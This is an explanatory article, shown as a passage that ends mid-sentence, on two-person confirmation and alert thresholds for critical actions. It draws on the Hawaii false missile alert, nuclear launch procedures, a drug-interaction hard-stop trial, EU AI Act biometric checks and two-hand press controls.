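# Two-person confirmation and alert thresholds for critical actions in human-supervised safety systems

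## What two-person confirmation and alert thresholds are for

A critical action is one that, if wrong, causes severe harm that is hard to undo. Examples include launching a nuclear missile, injecting a patient with a dangerous drug, wiring a company's cash to a foreign account, and sending a missile warning to every phone in a state. Organisations that take such actions commonly rely on two safeguards. Two-person confirmation requires two authorised people to each confirm the action before it goes ahead. An alert threshold is the level of measured risk at which a system alerts the operator, the person who supervises an automated system and can step in.

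Two-person confirmation is called two-person control in the military, dual authorisation in computer security, and the four-eyes principle in banking. It is also called a "two-handed procedure". The two confirmations usually come from two people, though in some systems a separate instrument or program supplies one of them. A two-handed procedure is different from the two-button control on a factory press, which only keeps one worker's hands away from the blade.

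Two-person confirmation is required for every action on a list, however safe a particular case looks. An alert sounds only when a measurement crosses the threshold, and otherwise the system runs without the operator's help. Many workplaces use both, so that after an alert, the action can't proceed until two people confirm it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule that controls whether a proposed action goes ahead can fail by allowing a harmful action, or by blocking a needed one or delaying it too long.

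On January 13, 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a live warning of a ballistic missile attack during a drill. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony to the US Senate for the Federal Communications Commission, McGinnis (2018) said that the recording that opened the drill contained the word "exercise" three times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer later stated that he had believed the attack was real. The agency had no procedure to prevent one person from issuing a live alert by mistake, and it took nearly 40 minutes to send a correction through the proper channels. Afterwards, MPR News (2018) reported, the agency began to require two credentialed warning officers to validate every alert and every test.

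Early on July 4, 2025, during a flood in Kerr County, Texas, a firefighter radioed to request a warning through CodeRED, the county's phone alert system. In recordings reviewed by CBS News, the dispatcher told him to stand by because a supervisor had to approve it. The county sheriff testified that the request came at 4:22 a.m. and a sergeant approved it one minute later, but the alert did not go out for another 40 minutes (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Another Texas Tribune account puts the alert at 4:40 a.m., with 1,113 recipients. Whichever time is correct, approval took about a minute, and most of the delay had other causes. The sheriff said the two dispatchers on duty were juggling a lot.

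It would therefore be wrong to blame the Kerr County delay on the supervisor's signature. Messages tend to be delayed when they pass through several people, whether or not anyone has to approve them. During the Eaton Fire in Los Angeles County in January 2025, one hand-off took about 25 minutes even though it involved no second signature. The consultancy McChrystal Group found in its review of the fire that commanders ordered new evacuation messages at about 3:00 a.m. and a separate emergency office sent them at 3:25 a.m.

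Requiring a second person to confirm an action adds a step, however, which matters most when minutes count. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces guidance on this from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Hawaii's new rule carries that risk because, in a real attack, finding a second officer would use up some of the time people have to take shelter.

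### What a second signature buys and costs

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives a simple formula for the trade-off between approving bad proposals and rejecting good ones. Suppose each of two reviewers approves a given kind of proposal with probability p, and they err independently. If both must approve, the proposal passes with probability p². If either approval is enough, it passes with probability p(2 − p). For p between 0 and 1, p² is smaller than p and p(2 − p) is larger. This holds for both good and bad proposals, so requiring a second approval lets through fewer bad proposals but also, unavoidably, fewer good ones.

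Suppose automation in a control room proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 998 are harmless and useful and 2 would be harmful. Suppose also that a reviewer approves 20% of the harmful actions and refuses 2% of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful actions that go ahead, per day | Harmless actions refused, per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.40 | 20.0 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 0.08 | 39.5 |
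| Two reviewers, either may approve | 0.72 | 0.4 |

With one reviewer, a harmful action gets through every 2.5 days. Requiring two approvals reduces this to about once every 12.5 days but roughly doubles wrongful refusals.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Sah and Stiglitz write the value of an organisation's decisions as αx₁f₁ − (1 − α)x₂f₂, where α is the share of proposals that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and f₁ and f₂ the probabilities that the organisation approves each kind. In the control room, the second signature prevents 0.32 harmful actions a day and adds about 19.6 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile if one harmful action does more harm than about 61 wrongful refusals. That is doubtful for a routine pump adjustment but easy to accept for an action that could kill somebody.

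The sum overstates the case for a second signature because it leaves out the extra working hours and delays of joint decisions, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) mentions. A single reviewer who went through all 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift would have less than 29 seconds for each, and a second reviewer would need another eight hours. The formula also assumes that the reviewers err independently. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, two reviewers catch no more errors than one.

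### The language of alerts

Nobody can carefully review 1,000 proposals a day, so designers often let a machine choose which ones a person sees. In the control room, software could score each proposal for risk, hold any that scores above the threshold and alert the operator. An alert for a real danger, such as a command that would open a valve while people are working on the pipe, is a hit. If the same command passes without an alert, that is a miss. An alert with no danger behind it, such as one for a routine valve test, is a false alarm. Most of the day's proposals are safe, and the software correctly raises no alert for them.

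The base rate is the share of all cases that are really dangerous, which here is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. Suppose the software catches both harmful actions and wrongly flags only 1% of the 998 harmless ones, or about 10. The operator then receives about 12 alerts a day, of which 2 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 17%. It is this low because the base rate is low. When danger is rare, even a small error rate among the many safe cases produces more false alarms than true ones.

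The designer could raise the threshold. Suppose the software then wrongly flags only 2 harmless actions a day but also misses one of the harmful ones. One in three alerts is now true, which is more pleasant for the operator, but one harmful action goes ahead every day unless another safeguard stops it. Requiring a second signature involves the same trade-off between letting harmful actions through and delaying harmless ones.

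Whether a low alert threshold is cautious depends on what the alert does. In the control room, an alert holds an action back, so a low threshold is the cautious setting against harmful actions. A flood siren starts an action, so raising its threshold prevents needless evacuations but makes late or missing warnings more likely. Designers should establish whether an alert holds back or starts an action before they describe any setting as cautious.

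These figures describe only the software. The outcome also depends on the operator, who may have automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a mild example from 2016, Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote that he had grown so comfortable with the company's Autopilot that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong. For example, the UK Post Office relied on an accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was faulty, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

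Automation bias makes a miss more dangerous than it would seem from the number of misses alone. An operator who has come to trust the software when it raises no alert will probably not examine the one harmful proposal it failed to flag.

### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the practice to the protection of valuables a century before the Cold War. People often assume it began with Cold War officers working in pairs with their launch keys.

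In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each of which took a different key. The railway kept the keys off the train so that nobody on board could open the safes, but thieves still opened them. One railway employee supplied a wax impression of one key, and the leader of the theft took an impression of the other key, which another employee kept in an unlocked cupboard at Folkestone. The locks were sound, but the railway had guarded the keys poorly and had not allowed for its own staff helping thieves.

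By 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association had advised safe-deposit companies to open and close vaults in the presence of two people, and to have a second person check the hour on any time lock. The committee was thinking mainly of lawsuits. A company could better defend itself against a customer's claim that something was missing if no employee could reach the customer's box alone.

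For nuclear weapons, the oldest document Pedersen found is a memorandum President Kennedy issued on June 6, 1962, about coded locks on weapons held by NATO members. Pedersen also cites a study that dates such locks to 1958. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims for the locks. The first was protection against the actions of "an individual psychotic".

It is uncertain how the practice spread from banks to weapons. Pedersen suggests that other industries copied the banks, but he found nothing documenting the years between 1914 and 1962. His dates are only those of the oldest papers he could find. No account of the 1855 robbery describes the safes as new, so two-lock safes were probably in use before then.

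### Malice and honest mistakes

Wiesner's first aim, like the railway's two locks, concerned people who might do harm on purpose. Pedersen found this insider threat in all eight modern industries he reviewed and considered defence against it perhaps the greatest advantage of two-person control. The Hawaii officer, by contrast, meant well but was mistaken. The official US definition, in NIST's *two-person control* entry, covers both cases by requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task.

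A two-person rule can guard against deliberate harm but do little to catch mistakes. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. Canadian and US regulators soon required two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot steps out, the replacement may be a crew member who cannot fly. That person can open the door or call for help if the remaining pilot tries to harm the passengers, but cannot be expected to notice a flying error. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the rule also let in people who may have passed a less stringent background check. Many pilots told the European regulator that the rule introduced more risks than it removed, and in late 2016 the regulator proposed to leave the decision to each airline.

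Two experienced colleagues who know the task and trust each other may be good at catching each other's slips, but they are also well placed to steal together. Casinos guard against this by having people from different parts of the organisation, such as a cashier and a member of the state gaming commission, watch the money count together. NIST suggests rotating the duty for the same reason. Two-person confirmation can still fail if someone forces both people at once. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, with help from an insider, seized the only two guards who had the vault's keys and combinations, poured a flammable liquid over them and left with three tons of gold.

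A second person can catch an honest mistake only if they are able to recognise the error and have not already accepted it. McGinnis told the Senate that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the Hawaii alert, because the officer who sent it was the only one who believed the attack was real. Her argument is convincing as long as the second officer relies on his own knowledge of the drill. A colleague who simply took the first officer's word that missiles were coming might well have signed off.

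The control room may need both kinds of protection on the same day. Suppose one of its two harmful proposals comes from a faulty sensor and the other from an employee who has tampered with the automation's settings. The second person needs to know the plant and check a different instrument to catch the faulty reading. To stop the tampering, that person must be free to refuse the employee, and the system must prevent the employee from giving both confirmations.

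## Deciding which actions need a second person

Designers should decide in advance and in writing which of the control room's 1,000 daily actions need two people, because an operator on a busy shift will find it hard to judge whether a colleague ought to look. To do this, they list the actions, rate each one for severity, reversibility and the time available, and then assign it one of five treatments.

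### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover everything the system and its staff can do, including rarely used commands. The entries that matter most are critical steps, which *The Hidden Power of Critical Steps* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes as single steps where a mistake is unrecoverable and could lead to disaster. Most steps in a dangerous procedure are not critical. For example, filling a tank to the wrong level may waste an afternoon, but opening it under pressure can kill the person at the hatch.

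Commands that change the safeguards also need a second person, even though they hurt nobody directly. An employee who can alter the control room's automation without a second person may be able to switch off every later confirmation. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes separate dual-authorisation controls for audit records and for changes to a system's configuration.

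Each action then gets three ratings:

- Severity is the worst harm the action could plausibly do, and to how many people. For public warnings, McGinnis recommended more than one credentialed person for alerts that affect a significant percentage of the population.
- Reversibility is whether somebody can notice a mistake and undo it before the harm happens. An undo command that nobody has ever tried should not count.
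- Time available is how long the action can wait before the waiting itself does harm.

The rating a command deserves can depend on the state of the rest of the system. Shutting down a pump is a small matter while the backup pump works but a serious one when it doesn't. NASA's *HR-34*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, addresses this problem in spacecraft. NASA requires the spacecraft to withstand at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even after another part of the system has failed. A hazard analysis determines whether it must withstand one such action, two or more. In the handbook's example, one command can disable the primary control equipment once the software has verified that the backup is available, but disabling the backup takes two independent commands.

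NASA's two commands may both come from the same operator. They protect against a slip of the hand, but an operator who has misunderstood the situation could still issue both.

### The five treatments

The examples below are for the control room. Another site would put different actions in each row.

| Treatment | Suitable for an action that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | can do little harm | Record a temperature reading |
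| Proceed with undo | could do harm, but slowly enough for someone to notice and reverse it | Raise a tank's target temperature by one degree |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | does moderate harm if wrong, is hard to reverse and can wait | Send a batch of product to waste in 30 minutes' time |
| One confirmation | could do serious harm, or could do severe harm but cannot wait for a second person | Restart a pump after a fault |
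| Two confirmations | could do severe harm that is hard to undo, and can wait | Open a valve on a pipe where people may be working |

An action can be undone only after a person or instrument detects that something has gone wrong. If the operator wouldn't learn of a wrong temperature until the next morning's laboratory results, the action belongs further down the table.

When an action goes ahead after a delay unless someone cancels it, silence counts as consent. This method takes almost no working time, but it gives no protection if the operator is away from the screen or has come to assume that the automation is right. The notice of a pending action should therefore reach a named person who has a quick way to cancel it.

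With a single confirmation, one authorised person decides. That person acts as a check on the software when the software proposes the action, but if they proposed it themselves, clicking "yes" only guards against accidental commands. The confirmation is somewhat more useful in NASA's handbook, where the software checks that conditions allow the command and the prompt describes the consequence, such as a loss of propulsion unless the backup is running.

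Before adding a second person, a designer should check whether a change to the equipment would move the action up the table. If the plant can hold a discarded batch in a spare tank for a day, sending it there is reversible and may need no confirmation.

### What the second person costs

Suppose a site takes 1,000 actions a day and a second person needs five minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take about 83 hours a day, more than ten full eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 20 most critical would take 100 minutes. Five minutes is a round figure, so a site should time its own checks before relying on these totals.

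The extra 81 hours or so add very little protection. At the earlier error rates of 20% for harmful actions and 2% for harmless ones, a second reviewer who checks everything prevents 0.32 harmful actions a day. Checking only the 20 actions on the short list prevents just as many if both of the day's harmful actions are on it. Preventing one harmful action takes about 260 hours of the second reviewer's time when checking everything, and about five hours when checking the short list. The second reviewer also adds about 19.6 wrongful refusals a day when checking everything, but only about one every three days when checking the short list.

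All this depends on the harmful actions being on the list. If one of the two is missing, it goes ahead without any check. The other gets past both reviewers 4% of the time, so an average of 1.04 harmful actions a day get through, compared with 0.08 if both are on the list. A single reviewer checking all 1,000 actions would let through only 0.40. Unlike a reviewer's lapse, which affects one action, a mistake in the list lets the same action through every time it comes up.

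The middle treatments limit this damage. If the missing action gets one confirmation instead of none, the total falls from 1.04 to 0.24 a day. Giving one confirmation to the 60 actions ranked just below the top 20 would take five hours a day, which one operator could manage. Designers who are unsure of their ratings would probably do better to add single confirmations than to lengthen the list of actions that need two people.

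### Actions that cannot wait

NIST's control on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), has a blank for each organisation to list the commands that need two people. Its guidance is mostly about insiders and collusion, but one sentence concerns emergencies. Under an older version, which the security company Tenable reprints, organisations were not to require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. The current version is milder and has them consider the risk of requiring it in such cases.

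The milder wording is more useful, because emergencies differ in how much a second check costs and how often it would find a mistake. Let q be the share of requests for an action that are wrong, and c the share of those that a second person would stop. Let H be the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from delaying a right one. A second confirmation then reduces total harm if

q × c × H > (1 − q) × D.

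If the second person stops 80% of wrong requests and one request in 100 is wrong, the check is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong action (H) is at least about 124 times the harm from delaying a correct one (D). If half of all requests are wrong, H only has to be 1.25 times D. An emergency shutdown usually fails this test, because a needless shutdown loses some production while a late one can kill people. One person should be able to stop the plant, but disabling the shutdown system should require two people to agree.

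D also depends on where the second person is. According to The Texas Tribune, a sergeant in Kerr County approved the flood alert within a minute. If the only authorised supervisor had been asleep at home, approval under the same rule could have taken much of the night.

Operators will still sometimes be alone in an emergency. An organisation can let one person override the rule, record the override and have a colleague review it immediately afterwards. NIST's catalogue includes a control for such audited overrides. Without an override, staff may share passwords to keep working, which makes the rule ineffective.

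### The missile alert in Hawaii

A ballistic missile warning seems an obvious exception to the two-person rule. The Hawaii Department of Defense estimated in *How long will it take for a North Korean missile to reach Hawaii?* (2017) that the flight would take about 20 minutes, leaving 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public after the US military notified the state. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2017) planned to sound the sirens and send the phone alert within 2 minutes of that notice. A five-minute check would have used at least a third of the time people had to find shelter.

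Yet the false alert of January 13, 2018 is a strong argument for a second officer. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission's investigation. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor played the drill recording over the phone without notice, and three warning officers heard it on a speaker. The one who mistook it for a real attack sent the alert two minutes later. The investigators could not interview him, so they could not fully judge his account of what he had believed.

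That officer did have to confirm. He chose the live alert from a menu that also held the test messages, and the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and the prompt did not show him the message again. Someone who believes that missiles are on the way will click "yes" to even a well-written prompt, but colleagues in the same room could have corrected the officer.

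By the test in the previous section, sending the live alert should therefore require two confirmations. Real missile attacks are extremely rare, while the agency ran drills regularly, so a large share of attempts to send the live alert were likely to be mistakes. The delay would also have been short, since the officer only had to ask a colleague who had heard the same call. This conclusion holds only if every shift has a second officer close to the terminal. For a state that cannot staff its night shift that way, an override for a lone officer may be better.

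When staff used the software's cancel command at 8:12, it stopped equipment from retransmitting the alert but did not recall the messages already on people's phones or tell anyone that the danger was over. The agency might have rated the alert as reversible because this command existed. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss a correction and then called the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where an official took less than a minute to agree on the type of message to use. The correction went out at 8:45. Nobody had prepared one beforehand, so staff spent most of the 38 minutes working out how to undo the mistake.

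After the false missile alert of 2018, Hawaii wrote a template for corrections, and its Department of Defense announced a cancellation command that works within seconds of an error. A faster correction shortens the panic but cannot prevent it, so sending an alert should still require two people. Applying the state's new two-person rule to tests also makes sense when tests and real alerts are in the same menu.

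Adopting the rule was quicker than building it into the software. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review for the governor, found that the alert software had no feature requiring two people to log in. It also found that not all shifts had required two people to send a missile alert, which suggests that some did. But the Commission's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, stated that the agency had not required a second officer's confirmation at all. Hara put the software work on two-person activation at 50% complete as of February 18, more than a month after the false alert. Until the vendor finished, the rule presumably depended on officers choosing to follow it.

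### A hard stop on a drug combination

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an experiment that began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and that an ethics board ended early. Researchers required a second person's involvement before anyone could prescribe warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

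The researchers randomly divided 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, into two groups. For one group, the ordering software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic and included instructions to contact the pharmacy in such cases, which in effect made the pharmacist the second person. Clinicians could also get past the block alone by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia, and they did so for seven alerts. For the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, as was the hospitals' usual practice.

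The block changed what clinicians prescribed. After 57% of the 194 blocks, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the software would have blocked an order. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients in the group with the block had their treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from half of the clinicians. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to stop the trial.

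For the 57% figure, the researchers counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder within ten minutes, even if the clinician had given up on a drug the patient needed. Strom and Schinnar also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. Four cases is a worrying number when the alerts involved only 52 patients, but there is no count of prevented bleeds to compare it with.

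The mistake was probably in the rating for time available. Most patients could wait while a clinician called the pharmacy, but some could not go without the drug for days, and the software blocked orders for both groups in the same way. The design set no limit on how long an order could stay blocked. If the pharmacy had received each blocked order and had to phone the clinician within an hour, the orders would still have needed a second person, and the three-day gaps might not have happened.

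Strom told HCPLive that such blocks "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The trial is not a case against prescribing alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and it singled out the trial's near-absolute block for delaying treatment.

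Hawaii's alert system needed a second person because a wrong alert reached the whole state and a colleague could have questioned it in seconds. In the hospitals, some blocked orders were right, and reaching the second person required a phone call that was not always made. Ranked by severity alone, both actions would have been in the bottom row of the table.

### Biometric matches under EU law

Legislators sometimes decide which actions need a second person. The European Union's AI Act does this for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on a street camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

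Article 14(5) requires two people to check a match only when somebody wants to act on it, so a camera system can compare thousands of faces without anyone's approval. This limits the extra work, as the control room's short list does. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but they don't need a second person to agree.

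Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Low severity cannot justify the exemption, because a false match in these fields can lead to a wrongful arrest or a refusal of entry. Lack of time could justify it when police are looking for an armed suspect in a crowded station. It seems a much weaker reason in an asylum case, where officials can usually wait for a second colleague to look at a photograph.

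The two-person duty does not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force six days before that date. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14(5), but the rules for this category of high-risk system now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. *AI Act update*, by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, also lists a final deadline of August 2, 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

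## Arranging two confirmations so that neither person can act alone

When an action requires two confirmations, the designer has to make sure that one person cannot supply both. By 1904, safe-deposit boxes took two keys so that neither the company nor the customer could open a box alone. But according to Pedersen, the bankers' committee of that year complained that attendants often handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight.

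### Choices for the designer

The control room's command to open a valve on a pipe where people may be working needs two confirmations. The two people who confirm it must be able to recognise a wrong command and free to refuse it, and they must also make a suitable pair. The U.S. Air Force's (2020) rules for work on nuclear weapons do not let two people with only interim certification form a team, or let a guard who controls entry to a restricted area pair with someone inside it. The control room could similarly let a trainee confirm only alongside a fully qualified operator. It also has to decide whether the person who requests an action counts as one of the two. Counting the requester saves time, but when the automation makes the request, two people should still confirm it.

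The two people can confirm at the same moment or one after the other. Simultaneous confirmation shows that both are present and makes it harder for one to use a key that the other left behind, but it requires both to be free at the same time. Confirming in sequence suits colleagues in different buildings and gives the second person time to review the action. However, the second person usually knows that the first has approved, which can make the second check less independent.

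Each person also needs something that the other lacks, such as a key, part of a secret, a personal account or a seat at a switch far from the other person's. Pedersen distinguishes engineered safeguards, such as a safe with two locks, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. The safe-deposit companies' engineered safeguard was sound, but their human safeguard was poor.

A confirmation should expire. If an operator checks at 9:00 that nobody is working on the pipe, a repair crew may still have arrived by 9:30. Five minutes might be a reasonable limit for the valve, and the confirmation should lapse at once if somebody changes the command.

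Cancelling should be easier than confirming. Either person should be able to withdraw until the valve starts to move, without the other's consent.

If the second person is away, the action should normally wait. A site that cannot accept the delay can authorise a third person in advance, which is much safer than letting the operator on duty use an absent colleague's key.

### Missile launch crews

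Two officers in an underground launch control centre look after ten of the United States' Minuteman nuclear missiles. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* describes the procedure that crews in South Dakota would have followed during the Cold War:

1. At the start of a shift, each officer put a personal padlock on the red metal box that held the two launch keys.
2. When a launch order arrived by radio, both officers checked it against secret authentication codes. They went on only if both agreed that it was genuine.
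3. Each officer removed their own padlock. They took the two keys, strapped themselves into their seats and put the keys into separate switches.
4. The deputy commander armed the missiles. In later years the crew also had to enter an unlock code.
5. On the commander's count, both officers turned their keys at the same moment.
6. The missiles then needed a second "vote" from outside the centre before they would launch.

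The key switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both keys, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes a more recent version in which a crew has to turn a key and three other switches simultaneously. The Albuquerque Journal's *ICBM test a work of human as well as technical coordination* adds that both officers use both hands. An officer who overpowered a colleague and took the key would still be unable to operate all four controls at once.

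The requirement for a second vote protects against two officers who conspire or who both misread an order. An officer told Wiese that one crew cannot launch by itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) suggest that this safeguard depends on other crews paying attention. They set a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes so that the other centres have time to notice a single launch command and block it. The timer would be pointless if one vote could never take effect, so a lone vote presumably launches the missile when the timer runs out unless another crew intervenes.

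The other rules fit this reading. At least two centres must normally monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could monitor it and block the launch, the missile's safety switch must stay locked in the safe position.

Wiese reports that any crew can try to block a launch, but several centres together can override a crew that blocks an authorised one. Without that override, a single disloyal or mistaken crew could prevent a launch the president had ordered. The Air Force therefore lets one crew delay an authorised launch but not stop it, which is sensible wherever a wrongful refusal could also do severe harm.

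The rules also let one officer sleep on duty, but both must stay awake if, for example, the container of authentication codes is unlocked, the blast door is not secure or most kinds of visitor are present. When only one centre is working, its launch panel may normally hold only the code that blocks a launch. To restore the ability to launch from that centre in a crisis, the Air Force puts two crews (four officers) in it, and both crews must authenticate the order.

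### Split vault combinations

A bank can fit a vault with two combination locks and give each combination to a different employee. Each dials while the other looks away, and the door opens only after both have finished. This is split knowledge, in which no one person knows everything the action requires. The bank has to change a combination whenever its holder leaves the job or may have revealed it.

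Splitting one lock's combination between two employees gives weaker protection than using two locks and giving each employee one combination. A six-digit lock has 1,000,000 possible combinations, but an employee who knows the first three digits has only 1,000 left to try. With two six-digit locks, an employee who knows one combination still faces 1,000,000 possibilities on the other.

Software can split a secret without this loss. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that treats the secret as the height at which a straight line begins. Each key holder receives the line's height at a different later step. Suppose the secret is 42 and the line rises by 17 at each step. Three key holders then receive 59, 76 and 93. The first two can subtract 59 from 76 to find the rise of 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to recover 42. Any other pair can also recover it. The holder of 59 alone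 cannot, because a line that passes through 59 could begin at any possible secret. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the secret.

During some maintenance at launch sites, the Air Force relaxes its two-person rule and lets one qualified person watch a door alone if two combination locks secure it and no individual knows both combinations. In one version of the procedure, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door to help detect entry, and confirms the number with someone off-site. Nobody may keep unused seals at the site, so an intruder who broke the seal would have no matching one to replace it.

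### Software that waits for a second account

In the control room, the software can hold a command until a second person approves it:

1. An operator logs in and asks to open valve 14. The software stores the exact command and the operator's name but does not send it.
2. The software notifies the people who may approve the command and leaves out the operator who requested it.
3. A second operator logs in, reads the valve number and checks that nobody is working on the pipe.
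4. The second operator approves or refuses the request.
5. Before it sends the command, the software checks that nobody has altered it, that the approval has not expired and that the plant is still in the right state. It sends the command once and records both names.

If the second operator approves "a valve change" without seeing the valve number, the requester could use that approval to open a different valve. If the approval can be reused, the requester could open the valve again the next day without asking the second operator.

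Confirmation from two accounts does not guarantee that two people confirmed. An operator with two accounts, or with a colleague's password, can approve their own request. An administrator can avoid the need for a second person by creating an account, resetting a password or removing valve 14 from the list, so those changes need two people too. The designer also has to look for ways to bypass the software, such as a panel beside the valve that still accepts commands directly.

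A second person can also repeat the task instead of approving a request. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh designed ISE-T, a system for computer administrators that Pedersen includes in his review, to work this way. Two administrators each carry out the same task on separate copies of a machine, and the system applies the change only if the results match. This roughly doubles the work, but the second administrator cannot just click "approve". The method suits rare changes to important settings better than daily actions such as opening a valve.

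### The two-hand control on a press

A two-hand control makes one worker use both hands, so that neither hand can be under the blade. Axelent's *Neue Normen zur Definition der Grundlagen von Handarbeitsplätzen* quotes the definition in the international standard ISO 13851, which requires both hands to start the dangerous movement and to keep it going, so the machine must stop if the worker lets go of either button.

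For the strictest type of control, ISO 13851 requires the worker to push both buttons within half a second of each other, so the press won't start if the worker has taped one button down to free a hand. The buttons must also be far enough apart, or have covers, so that the worker cannot push both with one hand or with a hand and an elbow.

The worker could still let go and reach for the blade before it stops, so the buttons have to be far enough away. The traditional formula for the safety distance is

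S = K × T + C,

where K is the speed of the hand, T the time the machine takes to stop after the worker lets go, and C an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the control reacts. The 2010 edition of the standard on distances, ISO 13855, used 1,600 mm per second for K and normally 250 mm for C with two-hand controls. If a press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, S = 1,600 × 0.2 + 250 = 570 mm.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced that edition. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the formula is now

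S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z.

D<sub>DS</sub> and Z replace the old allowance C. D<sub>DS</sub> accounts for reach, and Z accounts for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. K is 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms. If this speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm per second but must keep the distance at 500 mm or more. In all cases, the distance must be at least 100 mm.

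If D<sub>DS</sub> is still 250 mm and Z is zero, the distances for the same press are 650 mm at the higher speed and 570 mm after recalculation, as before. But Pilz notes that the new edition changed the formula for two-hand switches, so a designer should take D<sub>DS</sub> and Z from the standard itself, not from this example.

The stopping time needs regular checks. If worn brakes raise it from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the required distance becomes 730 mm, so buttons at 570 mm are 160 mm too close. Pilz advises using the highest of ten measurements. The standard does not cover hand-held controls that a worker can carry closer to the blade.

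A two-hand control protects only the person who presses the buttons. If a colleague also reaches into the press, each worker needs a separate pair of buttons, and the press should run only while all four are held down.

### Two out of two, or two out of three

A designer can authorise three people and require any two of them to agree. To compare this rule with others, suppose that each person independently approves a wrong action 10% of the time and blocks a right one 5% of the time. In practice, colleagues who share information and habits rarely err independently.

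One person passes an action with probability p, which is 0.10 for a wrong action and 0.95 for a right one. When two people must agree, the action passes with probability p², as in Sah and Stiglitz's formula.

With three people, an action can get two votes in two ways. All three may pass it, with probability p³. Or two may pass it while one blocks it. The probability of this is p²(1 − p) for any particular blocker, and there are three possible blockers. The total is

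3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For a wrong action this is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, or 2.8%, and for a right one it is about 99.3%. The same formula gives the chance that enough people are available. The last column below assumes each person is available 90% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong actions that pass | Right actions that pass | Enough people available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 95% | 90% |
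| Two of two must agree | 1% | 90.25% | 81% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Three of three must agree | 0.1% | 85.7% | 72.9% |

Two of three does better than one person in every column. Subtracting p from its formula shows when this holds:

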